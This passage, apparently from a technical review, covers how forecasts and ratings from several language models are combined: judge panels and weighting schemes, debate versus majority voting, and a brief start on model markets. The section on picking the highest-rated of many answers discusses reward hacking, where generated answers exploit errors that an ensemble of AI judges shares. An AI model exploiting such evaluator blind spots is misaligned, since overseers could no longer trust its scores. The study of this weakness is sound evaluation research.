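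Whether to use the mean or the median depends on the kind of answer. For weights and prices, where one guess can be ten times too high, Talebirad and colleagues found that the median clearly beat the mean. Probabilities cannot be that far off, and the results for them are mixed. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the median of four models scored 0.215, the mean 0.219 and the best single model 0.217. On Douven's questions, the median did worse than the mean. Neither result is a strong reason to switch from the mean to the median for probabilities.

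Whether to drop a weak model depends on how much worse it is and how differently it forecasts. Suppose the average of five models has a Brier score of 0.15. By the test above, adding a sixth model that scores 0.16 helps if its forecasts typically differ from that average by more than 11 percentage points. If the sixth model scores 0.20, they must differ by more than 24 points. A slightly worse past score is therefore a poor reason to drop a model, especially one that often disagrees with the others, but a much worse score is usually reason enough.

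A user with few resolved questions can cautiously use other tests to identify weak models. Among the 19 models in the Kickstarter study, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, explained about a third of the variation in forecasting accuracy. Scores on a broad knowledge test and a programming test explained less than a tenth each.

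## Panels of model judges on labelled items

Anyone who averages forecasts has to wait for events to resolve before learning which models are weak. When models instead grade essays, check answers or compare two replies, people can label a sample of the items within days and use those labels to fit weights, drop bad judges or correct a panel that is too strict. But good labels are scarce. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, points out that two standard test sets for model judges have human ratings for only 360 dialogue replies and 1,600 news summaries.

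### Different scales and divided opinions

Judges use rating scales differently. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), researchers averaged three models' scores for computer-generated diagnoses. The panel was consistently stricter than human experts, so the researchers later calibrated it on 300 expert scores.

In a simple average, judges whose ratings are more spread out have more influence on which items rank highest. If one judge's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and another's only 0.5, the first has three times as much influence. Rescaling every judge's ratings to the same mean and spread gives the judges equal influence. A judge that takes one point off every item does not change the ranking, even without rescaling.

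The correct answer can also be a matter of opinion. Language-inference tests ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and people often disagree. Suppose 60% of people choose the first label, 30% the second and 10% the third, and every model on a panel chooses the first. The panel is right if the most common human label counts as correct. If its answers are used to estimate how opinion divides, the squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The answers of m randomly chosen people would have an expected squared error of 0.54/m, so the panel is about as accurate as two people, however many models it has. Weighting the models differently cannot change this, because they all gave the same answer.

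Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, made this comparison with 32 models and three datasets that have 100 human labels per item. The panel's answers matched the division of human opinion about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would. They estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

### The early case for panels

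In 2024, researchers who used a model as a judge usually chose one large model, GPT-4. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges checked answers to factual questions against a reference answer, and the panel decided by majority vote. The table shows agreement with human judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

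| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best of the three small models | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost seven to eight times less. But most of the improvement came from the small models rather than from voting. On Natural Questions, Haiku alone beat GPT-4 by 0.122, and voting added only 0.014. GPT-4's prompt was also unsuitable, since telling it not to overthink raised its score on that dataset from 0.627 to 0.725.

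The panel also removed the need to choose a single small model. Haiku was the best small model on two datasets and Command R on the third, so a user without labels could not have known which to pick. The panel also reduced favoritism by diluting each model's bias toward itself. On one set of questions, each model got its most inflated score when it judged itself. Verga and colleagues worked at Cohere, which makes Command R.

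### Nine judges and three weighting schemes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested a larger panel against its best member. The nine judges came from seven model families and labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. One hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. The judges also compared pairs of replies from RewardBench, a test of whether a judge prefers the better reply.

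The effective number of models was between 2.0 and 2.5 on all four datasets. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

The study compared majority voting with three ways of weighting judges unequally. Accuracy weights count each judge in proportion to its accuracy. Correlation weights favor judges whose errors differ from the others'. The study fitted both on four fifths of the items and scored them on the rest. The third, Dawid and Skene's method, uses no labels.

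| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Correlation weights | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

Weighting judges by accuracy labelled two more items correctly out of 1,000 on MNLI and did not improve results elsewhere, but this is a weak test of unequal weights. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so their weights were nearly equal. The five least accurate judges had a combined weight of 3.30 and the four most accurate had 2.78, so the weights could not overturn a five-to-four majority. They could only break ties, which occurred on 11 items.

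Correlation weights gained 1.4 percentage points on RewardBench and lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. The weights don't depend on how accurate each judge is, so a judge can get a large weight just because its errors are unusual.

The best single judge beat every combination on three of the four datasets. It was chosen using the same items it was scored on, which slightly inflates its score, but luck in choosing among nine judges cannot explain a lead of 6.5 points over majority vote on SNLI. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges would have made the panel more accurate.

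### Dawid and Skene's method

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the right answers. It alternates between two estimates:

1. Give each item a provisional label, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing its answers with the provisional labels.
3. Use those error rates to calculate how probable each label is for each item.
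4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the provisional labels, until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose judges A, B and C answer yes or no on 100 items. They all agree on 60. A disagrees with the other two on 3 items, B on 12 and C on 25, so their error rates against the majority vote are 3%, 12% and 25%.

For simplicity, assume that yes and no are equally common and that each judge has the same error rate on both. A judge with error rate e then multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by (1 − e)/e, which is 32.3 for A, 7.3 for B and 3 for C. When A disagrees with B and C, the odds are 32.3 to 22 (7.3 × 3) in A's favor.

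| Votes | Items | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 60 | 99.9% |
| A disagrees | 3 | 40.5% |
| B disagrees | 12 | 93.0% |
| C disagrees | 25 | 98.8% |

After one round, the method picks A's answer on the three items where A was outvoted. Repeating step 2 with these probabilities lowers A's estimated error rate to 2.5% and raises B's to 13.3% and C's to 27.4%, so A gains even more influence. This is reasonable if the judges' errors are independent, because the judge who agrees most with the others is probably the most accurate.

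For each judge, the full method estimates a separate probability for every combination of true label and answer, which takes 20 numbers on a five-point scale. In Ahn's tests with samples of 50 items, it did worse than the simple average on all three datasets.

### When agreement is mistaken for accuracy

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that judges err independently given the true label. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses the method to flag unreliable verdicts, notes this assumption. When judges share errors, the method can rate them as skilled because they agree.

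Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items and err independently. Two others are right on only 70% but always agree with each other. A majority vote of all five is right 84.8% of the time.

The two copies appear to have an error rate of 15.9% when measured against that vote, although their true rate is 30%. This is because they always vote together, so the majority goes against them only when all three independent judges disagree with them. The independent judges appear to have an error rate of 22.1%, although their true rate is 20%. The method therefore gives each copy more weight than each of the more accurate independent judges.

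After one round, the three independent judges can still outvote the copies if all three agree. After the second round, the combined answer is always the copies' answer, and accuracy falls to 70%, almost 15 points below the simple majority vote.

Real judges are rarely exact copies of each other, and the method loses less in practice. In the nine-judge study, it lost 1.3 points on MNLI and gained 0.8 on AlphaNLI, but a user without labels could not have known whether it was helping or hurting.

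### Weights from how answers predict one another

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, propose two other rules that need no labels. The first, Optimal Weight, gives a judge with accuracy x on questions with K options a weight of

ln((K − 1)x/(1 − x))

With two options, each judge's weight is the log-odds of its being right. A judge with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% gets 0.41, so one 90% judge outvotes five 60% judges. Ai and colleagues prove that no other rule is more accurate on average if the judges' errors are independent.

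Without labels, the judges' accuracies have to be estimated from how well their answers predict one another. On two-option questions, independent judges with accuracies x and y agree with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If all three judges are better than chance, the only accuracies that fit these figures are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C.

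The second rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, takes the vote count for each answer and subtracts the support expected from the other judges if each judge in turn had given a different answer. The answer with the largest difference wins. For two options in random order, this is equivalent to weighting each judge's vote in proportion to its average agreement with the others. In the example, the weights are 0.70 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.64 for C.

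Both rules are still vulnerable to shared errors, since both treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. But Inverse Surprising Popularity makes only one pass, so it does not reinforce its own mistakes. For the five judges in the previous example, it gives each copy a weight of 0.715 and each independent judge a weight of 0.65, and it produces the same answers as a majority vote.

Ai and colleagues tested panels of four models on three datasets: 56,380 pairs of replies from UltraFeedback, 109,820 four-option questions from MMLU, and 11,785 predictions of whether mothers in the Indian health program ARMMAN would listen to their next call. The table gives the results for the four strongest models.

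| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 73.08% | 90.10% | 85.49% |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |
| Optimal Weight | 73.66% | 90.37% | 85.78% |
| Best single model | 73.14% | 91.02% | 85.32% |

Optimal Weight scored 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than majority vote. The gains are too large to be chance with so many questions, but majority vote is a weak baseline with a panel of four. The panel often splits two to two on two-option questions, and majority vote then picks an answer at random, so almost any sensible way of breaking ties would improve on it.

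The published scores suggest that this is much of what happened. When Ai and colleagues replaced the panel's Llama model with a much smaller one, Optimal Weight's scores stayed at exactly 73.66% on UltraFeedback and 85.78% on ARMMAN. Llama's vote therefore seems never to have affected the result, which would make the rule equivalent to a plain majority vote of the other three models. The researchers did not test that majority vote as a baseline.

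The largest gain came from a panel with one strong model, Phi-4, and three weak ones. On ARMMAN, majority vote scored 70.10% and Optimal Weight 84.30%. Optimal Weight also scored exactly 84.30% with three other panels that combined Phi-4 and GPT-3.5 with different Qwen and Llama models, so it was probably just reproducing Phi-4's answers. A second version of Optimal Weight, which estimated accuracies from the answers of Inverse Surprising Popularity, scored 68.53% with the first panel, worse than majority vote. Finding the one good model without labels is valuable, but here it depended on the estimation method.

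### Choosing the highest-rated answer

People often use ratings to choose among answers. For example, a model writes 32 answers to a question, and the user keeps the one with the highest average rating. An answer can get a high rating because it is good or because the judges overrate it, so the winner tends to be both better than average and overrated.

Suppose the quality of the answers and the errors of each of five judges are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are unrelated to quality. If the judges' errors are independent, the best-rated of 32 answers is overrated by 0.38 on average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is overrated by 0.98, and five sixths of this comes from errors that all five judges share. With only two answers, at the same correlation, the figure would be 0.27. Choosing from more answers gives a better answer on average,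 but one whose rating is more inflated by the judges' shared errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general limit on this effect in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If v describes the spread of the average rating's error and K is the number of answers, the expected overrating is at most √(2v ln K), plus any bias that applies equally to all answers to the question. The proof assumes that very large errors are rare.

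They also prove that the ratings alone cannot reveal a shared error, just as agreement among forecasts cannot. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the ratings look exactly as they would if long answers really were better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that checks the answer.

Afrin and Shihab tested six rules for selecting answers using five automated judges. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. The simple average selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, chosen using other problems, and 9.2% for CARE, a method that tries to separate quality from shared bias. Weights based on the judges' error covariances, the lowest of the five ratings, and an average with a penalty for disagreement each reached 10.8%, one more problem than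 the simple average.

None of these differences from the simple average was statistically significant. Only about 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so the test could easily have missed a useful improvement. The five-judge average did improve on single judges, selecting correct answers 2.8 points more often than they did on average and giving less inflated scores to the answers it selected.

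### Which panels benefit from unequal weights

Unequal weights can help more when judges differ widely in reliability. Ahn's method, AGORA, estimates how sharply each judge's ratings rise with an item's quality, and where on the quality scale each judge moves from one rating to the next. It needs no labels, and on a five-point scale it estimates only five numbers per judge. It also lets ratings on related criteria, such as coherence and relevance, inform one another.

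Ahn drew 100 random panels of five models from a pool of ten and measured how well each panel's combined ratings ranked summaries, dialogue replies and translations. The table shows the average rank correlation with human ratings.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.543 | 0.703 | 0.434 |
| Scale correction, equal weights | 0.551 | 0.703 | 0.435 |
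| Average without the least-agreeing judge | 0.562 | 0.710 | 0.437 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 0.561 | 0.717 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.568 | 0.729 | 0.439 |

AGORA beat the simple average in nearly every panel, although the panels share the same ten models and items. The gain was 0.025 for summaries, 0.026 for dialogue and 0.005 for translations. Correcting for differences in how judges use the scale contributed little to these gains. Dropping the judge that agreed least with the others achieved about three quarters of the gain for summaries, about a quarter for dialogue and over half for translations. AGORA assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and Ahn warns that it inherits any bias they all share.

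Weighting judges has less room to improve results when the judges are the strongest models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, and their majority vote was right on 93.3%. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five much weaker open-weight models. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers on exams. With only three judges of nearly equal skill, unequal weights would rarely change the result.

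Adding weaker judges made the errors less correlated but did not reliably make the panel more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added the five open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models, the effective number of models rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three best models alone were still more accurate. On a second dataset, about the safety of replies, the mixed panel was more accurate than those three, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

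Hossain and colleagues also tried to improve on majority voting when deciding which verdicts to trust. One of their rules discounts agreement among judges that tend to make the same mistakes, and another counts only support from outside a group with a known bias. The second rule helped when they created the kind of errors it was designed to handle. They then used 100 labelled examples to train a program to choose among the rules. On eight fact-checking datasets, it chose plain majority voting every time.

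Changing the panel's membership may be a better use of labels than fitting weights. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced at most two of them with less accurate but less similar models. This raised majority-vote accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points on every dataset, but they chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the true gain is probably smaller. A user with a few hundred labels should first check whether the best judge beats the panel, since on SNLI the gap between them was nine times the largest gain from any weighting scheme.

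## Controlled experiments on debate

Debate lets models change their answers, whereas weighting, selection and recalibration work with the answers already given. Debate also takes more model calls, so the most informative experiments compare it with a vote or average over the same number of answers.

### The usual procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later experiments follow. Several copies of a model, called agents, first answer a question independently. Each agent then reads the others' answers and reasoning and gives a new answer. This step can repeat for several rounds before a majority vote or an average combines the final answers.

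Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds of debate. They reported gains on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. Their debates also beat a majority vote, but the vote used fewer model calls, so the comparison could not show whether the exchange itself helped.

### An urn model of debate

Choi, Zhu and Li argue in *Debate or Vote* that exchanging answers should make no difference on average. Their model works as if each agent had its own urn of balls, each marked with one possible answer. To answer a question, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. After reading a round of answers, it adds one matching ball for each answer, including its own.

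Suppose three agents each start with an urn containing three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. After the first round, every agent adds the same three balls, so each urn contains eight.

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Share of right balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
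| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

The shares in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%. The debate can move the agents toward or away from the right answer, but the expected change is zero. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Voting helps even before any debate, when at least two of the three agents are right 64.8% of the time. A vote after one round of debate is right slightly less often (64.2%), because all three urns have shifted in the same direction and the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

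The proof assumes that each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This holds for identical agents that all read one another. When agents differ, a weak one can gain by reading stronger ones, but Choi and colleagues show that a measure of the whole group's belief still does not change on average.

The more doubtful assumption is that agents only count answers. In the urn model, a careful proof and a careless guess each add one ball.

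### Debate and voting on benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks, including tests of arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The table shows average accuracy when each copy could read all the others' responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote of the five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
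| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote won with far fewer model calls, so an equal number of calls could only have strengthened the result. But the Qwen average depends heavily on one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks together, debate was slightly ahead, at 73.4% to 73.2%. With Llama, the vote still led by 2.5 percentage points when arithmetic was left out.

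The researchers also tried to steer debates toward correct answers. When they prevented any agent that had found the right answer from changing it, accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9% with Qwen. This requires an answer key, so they also tried two versions that don't need one, in which agents favored the previous round's majority answer. These reached 76.3% at best, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the vote.

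In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng formed 80 teams of three different small models. They compared each team's three-round debate with a vote of nine independent answers from the same models, so both methods used the same number of answers. The debates scored 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 1.6 points for the difference. Giving more accurate models more weight in the vote widened the gap. The paper's debates among copies, described in the first section, also used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, mostly for rereading.

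Agents in the debates changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, so their beliefs drifted toward the truth, unlike in the urn model. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat. But collecting more independent answers and voting on them improved accuracy at least as much.

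Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical problem that can make debate look worse than it is. Some models reason at such length that the transcript fills the space available for text. They then return empty answers, which count as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before the researchers fixed this problem and by 0.06 points afterwards.

Other comparisons with similar budgets gave mixed results. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was only slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In *MADIAVE*, debate beat voting with the same number of calls, particularly when product attributes were hard to infer.

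*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes two further tests. In one, a single model call matched or beat five multi-agent designs that had the same limit on reasoning tokens. In the other, debate beat voting by 1.3 points, which was within the margin of error. In that same test, no combination of answers from an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family.

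### Confidence, diversity and private critique

In 2026, several research groups studied what would make a debate drift toward the truth. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents state how confident they were. Right answers can then count for more if they tend to come with higher confidence. In the urn example, if each right answer added two balls and each wrong answer added one, the expected share of right balls would rise from 60% to 66% after one round. Zhu and colleagues prove that debate drifts upward in this way when confidence is positively correlated with correctness.

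They also made the starting answers more diverse by generating ten and keeping the five that differed most from one another. With the Qwen model, this raised the chance from 79% to 91% that at least one starting answer was right. This selection does not change how agents respond to one another.

Averaged over six benchmarks, debate with both changes scored 76.0% with Qwen and 70.8% with Llama, compared with 74.3% and 68.5% for a majority vote and 70.3% and 66.7% for ordinary debate. But the researchers had trained the debating models to express and use confidence, on questions like those in four of the six benchmarks. When they trained the models to combine answers without rewarding well-calibrated confidence, the scores were 74.0% and 70.0%. Confidence therefore seems to have added 0.9 to 2.0 points. A vote could also weight the first answers by this confidence, without any debate, but the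 main results do not include that comparison.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a step that they call private critique. After reading the other answers, each agent judges the arguments for itself and changes its belief accordingly. In the urn model, this amounts to adding a ball of the agent's own choosing. If the agent adds one such ball per round, the expected change in its belief is

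(chance that the added ball is right − current belief) / number of balls after the round

If the agents in the example choose the right ball 80% of the time, their average belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 62.2%, 63.6% and 64.6% over three rounds. Each round helps less than the one before because the urn already contains more balls. The agents also read increasingly similar texts and their errors become more correlated, which makes the final vote less useful. This could explain why the debates in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* stopped improving after the first exchange.

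### A right answer that others can check

A majority vote fails when only a minority of the agents has the right answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the difference between debate and a vote on the first answers into three parts:

gain = (share of questions with an outvoted right answer × how often debate recovers it) + (share where the vote fails and no agent is right × how often debate finds the answer) − (share where the vote is right × how often debate spoils it)

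They applied this to four slightly altered copies of a small Qwen model, chosen to complement one another. On 300 general knowledge questions, the first vote was right 72.3% of the time, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%. Debate could therefore have gained up to 11.7 points by recovering outvoted answers. It gained 4.0 points, for a final accuracy of 76.3%.

This comparison used a vote of only four answers, but the researchers also compared ordinary debate with a vote of 20 answers under a matched budget. With Qwen3 4B, debate averaged 74.8% and voting 71.6%. With another small model, OLMo 3 7B, debate averaged 60.1% and voting 58.2%. Most of debate's lead with Qwen came from 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without those questions, the lead falls from 3.2 points to 0.8.

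The result also depends on the model. Debate gained almost nothing over a vote with Qwen2.5 3B, an older and smaller model. Tests on older models may therefore understate how much the strongest current models could gain from debate, though stronger models also make fewer mistakes for debate to correct.

Zhao and colleagues tested directly whether good reasoning persuades agents. They selected debates in which agents had proposed both right and wrong answers, then removed every stated answer from the reasoning. Correct reasoning moved an agent further toward the right answer than equally long faulty reasoning did, for both models and both sets of questions. This is the clearest evidence against the assumption that agents only count answers.

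In a related test, three short messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5% on average. Three messages supporting a wrong answer might have been equally persuasive, so this gain alone does not show good judgment.

If debate helps mainly when an agent has found the right answer but the vote would miss it, debating every question is wasteful. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one agent answers alone and consults others only when the probabilities of the words in its answer indicate doubt. This used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

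These improvements depend on agents recognizing a good argument. Agents can check a step in a calculation, but no one can check a forecast until the outcome is known, so success on exam questions may not carry over to forecasts.

### Forecasts before and after an exchange

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested debate on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. In groups of three, models forecast independently, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. The median of the three was the group's forecast in each round. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others contained three copies of one of these models. The models in a group either all received the full background information or each received a different part of it.

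| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

With different models and shared information, log loss fell by 0.020, or 4%, with a margin of error of about 0.016. The p-value of 0.017 is not corrected for the four tests that were run. The simplest correction multiplies it by four, which gives 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The similar improvement with divided information is mildly encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation because both conditions used the same questions and models. Copies of one model did slightly worse after the exchange, a difference that chance could explain.

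The background information, which a model had summarized from comments on Metaculus, did not significantly improve even the first forecasts. The models therefore had little useful information to pool, although Schneider and Schramm had expected them to benefit from pooling different facts. As a result, the experiment provides little evidence about debates in which each model knows something important that the others do not.

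Some of the improvement after models read each other's forecasts could also come from the median moving closer to the simple average. Suppose three models forecast 10%, 20% and 60%. Their median is 20% and their simple average is 30%. If each model reads the other forecasts and moves to the average, the median rises to 30% without any new information about the event. Scoring the simple average of the first forecasts would test this.

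### Groups that talk until they agree

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, imitated human group discussions more closely. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite first answered alone. They then exchanged messages of about seven words until all three declared the same answer or ten rounds had passed. Almost every group reached a consensus.

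In one study, language models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar in each of 14 photographs. The true numbers ranged from 38 to 589. The researchers measured the squared error of the base-10 logarithm, so an estimate of double the true number counts as much as an estimate of half. The average of a group's first estimates had an error of 0.195, and the group's consensus had an error of 0.164, which is 16% lower. This means a typical estimate was off by a factor of about 2.8 for the average and about 2.5 for the consensus.

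The discussion itself seems to have helped. Models that saw only one another's numbers and revised their estimates without talking improved less. The error of a single estimate was 0.230 before the discussion and 0.159 when models gave private estimates afterward.

In a second study, the models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Human reviewers had selected half of them for oral presentation and rejected the rest. Consensus ratings predicted these decisions better than the average of each group's first ratings, measured by the Brier score. The improvement varied widely across groups, with a mean only a quarter of its standard deviation.

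The models also predicted 12 group winners and 32 knockout matches at the 2026 World Cup before each round began. The average of four consensus forecasts was more accurate than the average of twelve independent forecasts on 31 of the 44 events, and was about as accurate as betting-market prices. In another study, discussion also helped groups of models recognize harmful behavior in records of an AI agent's work.

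In the jar study, debate among three copies of the same model did not significantly improve on the average of their first estimates for any of the three models tested. The same was true in a smaller test with 20 of the conference papers. Both results agree with Schneider and Schramm's result and with the urn model, which predicts no average gain from debate among identical agents.

But a single model often did better than the mixed group. Gemini's own average beat the consensus on the jars and the World Cup, and Claude's did so on the conference papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues point out that a user could not have known in advance which model would be best for each task.

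This pattern may arise because the most accurate model is also the most persuasive, though the experiments did not test this. Discussion would then give that model's estimate more weight than a simple average does. The consensus would beat the average but not the best model, and copies of one model would gain nothing because none is better than the others. Fitted weights could produce the same improvement without a discussion if the user had enough past answers to estimate them.

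### Why some of the p-values are too small

For the jar study, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues report a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸³. They calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples from their collected estimates, averaging each sample, and testing whether the averages of consensus estimates had lower errors than the averages of independent ones. Every sample came from the same estimates of the same 14 photographs, so drawing more samples makes the p-value smaller without adding evidence about how the models would do on a new photograph.

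A test that treats each photograph as one observation can't produce such a result. Even if the consensus had been better on all 14, a standard test based on signs or ranks would give a p-value of at least 2/2¹⁴, or 0.00012. The researchers also report a p-value of about 10⁻⁷ for the comparison between 0.195 and 0.164. That calculation treats 167 groups as independent, but about 12 groups judged each photograph and were all affected by how easy or hard it was, so this p-value is probably too small as well.

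The researchers acknowledge that they could make any real difference as statistically significant as they liked by generating more answers, and they also report tests that count each item once. For the World Cup, that test gives a p-value of 0.0016, and counting 31 wins in 44 events gives about 0.01. Either is good evidence of a difference on this kind of question, though much weaker than a p-value of 10⁻⁸³ would suggest.

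### Equal numbers of model calls

The studies differ in how many calls they allowed each method. In the table, a call is one answer or message from a model.

| Study | Calls for debate | Calls for the vote or average | Result for debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate or Vote* | 15 to 30 | 5 | Lower average accuracy |
| Zhu and colleagues | 25 or more | 5 | 1.7 and 2.4 points higher, after training |
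| *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams | 9 | 9 | 1.0 point lower |
| *MADIAVE* | 10 | 10 | Higher accuracy |
| Zhao and colleagues, ordinary debate | 20 | 20 | 3.2 and 1.9 points higher |
| Schneider and Schramm, different models | 6 | 3 | Log loss 0.020 and 0.022 lower |
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, jar study | 6 to 33 | 3 | Squared log error 16% lower |

Neither of the last two studies compared debate with an average of the same number of model calls. For Schneider and Schramm, a rough estimate suggests that the extra calls explain little of the improvement. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, using the median of five forecasts from one model instead of a single forecast lowered log loss by 0.013. If forecasts vary as much in Schneider and Schramm's study, asking each of the three models twice would lower the group's log loss by about 0.003. The observed improvement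 was 0.020, although its margin of error includes much smaller effects.

The jar study tests this more directly. Averaging all 36 independent estimates of a photograph gave a larger error than averaging the 12 consensus estimates. Averaging that many estimates leaves mainly the error they share, so discussion seems to have reduced an error that averaging more estimates could not.

### New information or recalibration

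On exam questions, it is fairly easy to tell whether debate adds information, because recalibration changes a group's confidence but not its preferred answer. When a debate overturns a wrong majority, as the mixed teams in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* did 64% of the time, the agents must have used something besides the vote count. The same study shows that debate may still be no better than using the model calls to collect more independent answers.

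When the judgments are probabilities, debate can improve the score through recalibration alone. In the World Cup study, the researchers scored the probability given to the betting market's favorite, and favorites won 35 of the 44 events (80%). If the independent average had given every favorite a 65% chance and the consensus had given 75%, the consensus would have had a Brier score 0.019 lower and been more accurate on exactly the 35 events that favorites won. The consensus was actually more accurate on 31 events, so greater confidence in favorites could explain much of the result.

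The jar estimates could have improved in a similar way. If the models' first guesses were usually too low and discussion raised them all by the same percentage, the error would fall even if the models got no better at telling fuller jars from emptier ones. A correction fitted on other photographs could reduce the simple average's error in the same way.

Schneider and Schramm found no consistent change in calibration after debate, which weakly suggests that debate helped in their experiment by adding information rather than by recalibrating the forecasts. But they had only 202 questions spread across several probability ranges, so a modest change would be hard to detect. A better test would give both methods the same number of calls, apply the same kind of recalibration to the independent average and to the forecasts after debate, and compare the two on held-out questions. If debate still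 scored better, it would have added information that the simple average lacked.

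## Markets and wagers among model agents

In a market, models influence one another through bets instead of arguments. Human prediction markets suggest that this can work well. Douven found that the simple average of 15 models had roughly twice the Brier score (lower is better) of the human traders' market price. But human traders have different information and keep reacting to news, whereas copies of one model with the same prompt all have the same information. Whether a market of models can beat an average therefore depends on what information each model has and whether it updates its forecast in response to the price.

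### The logarithmic market scoring rule

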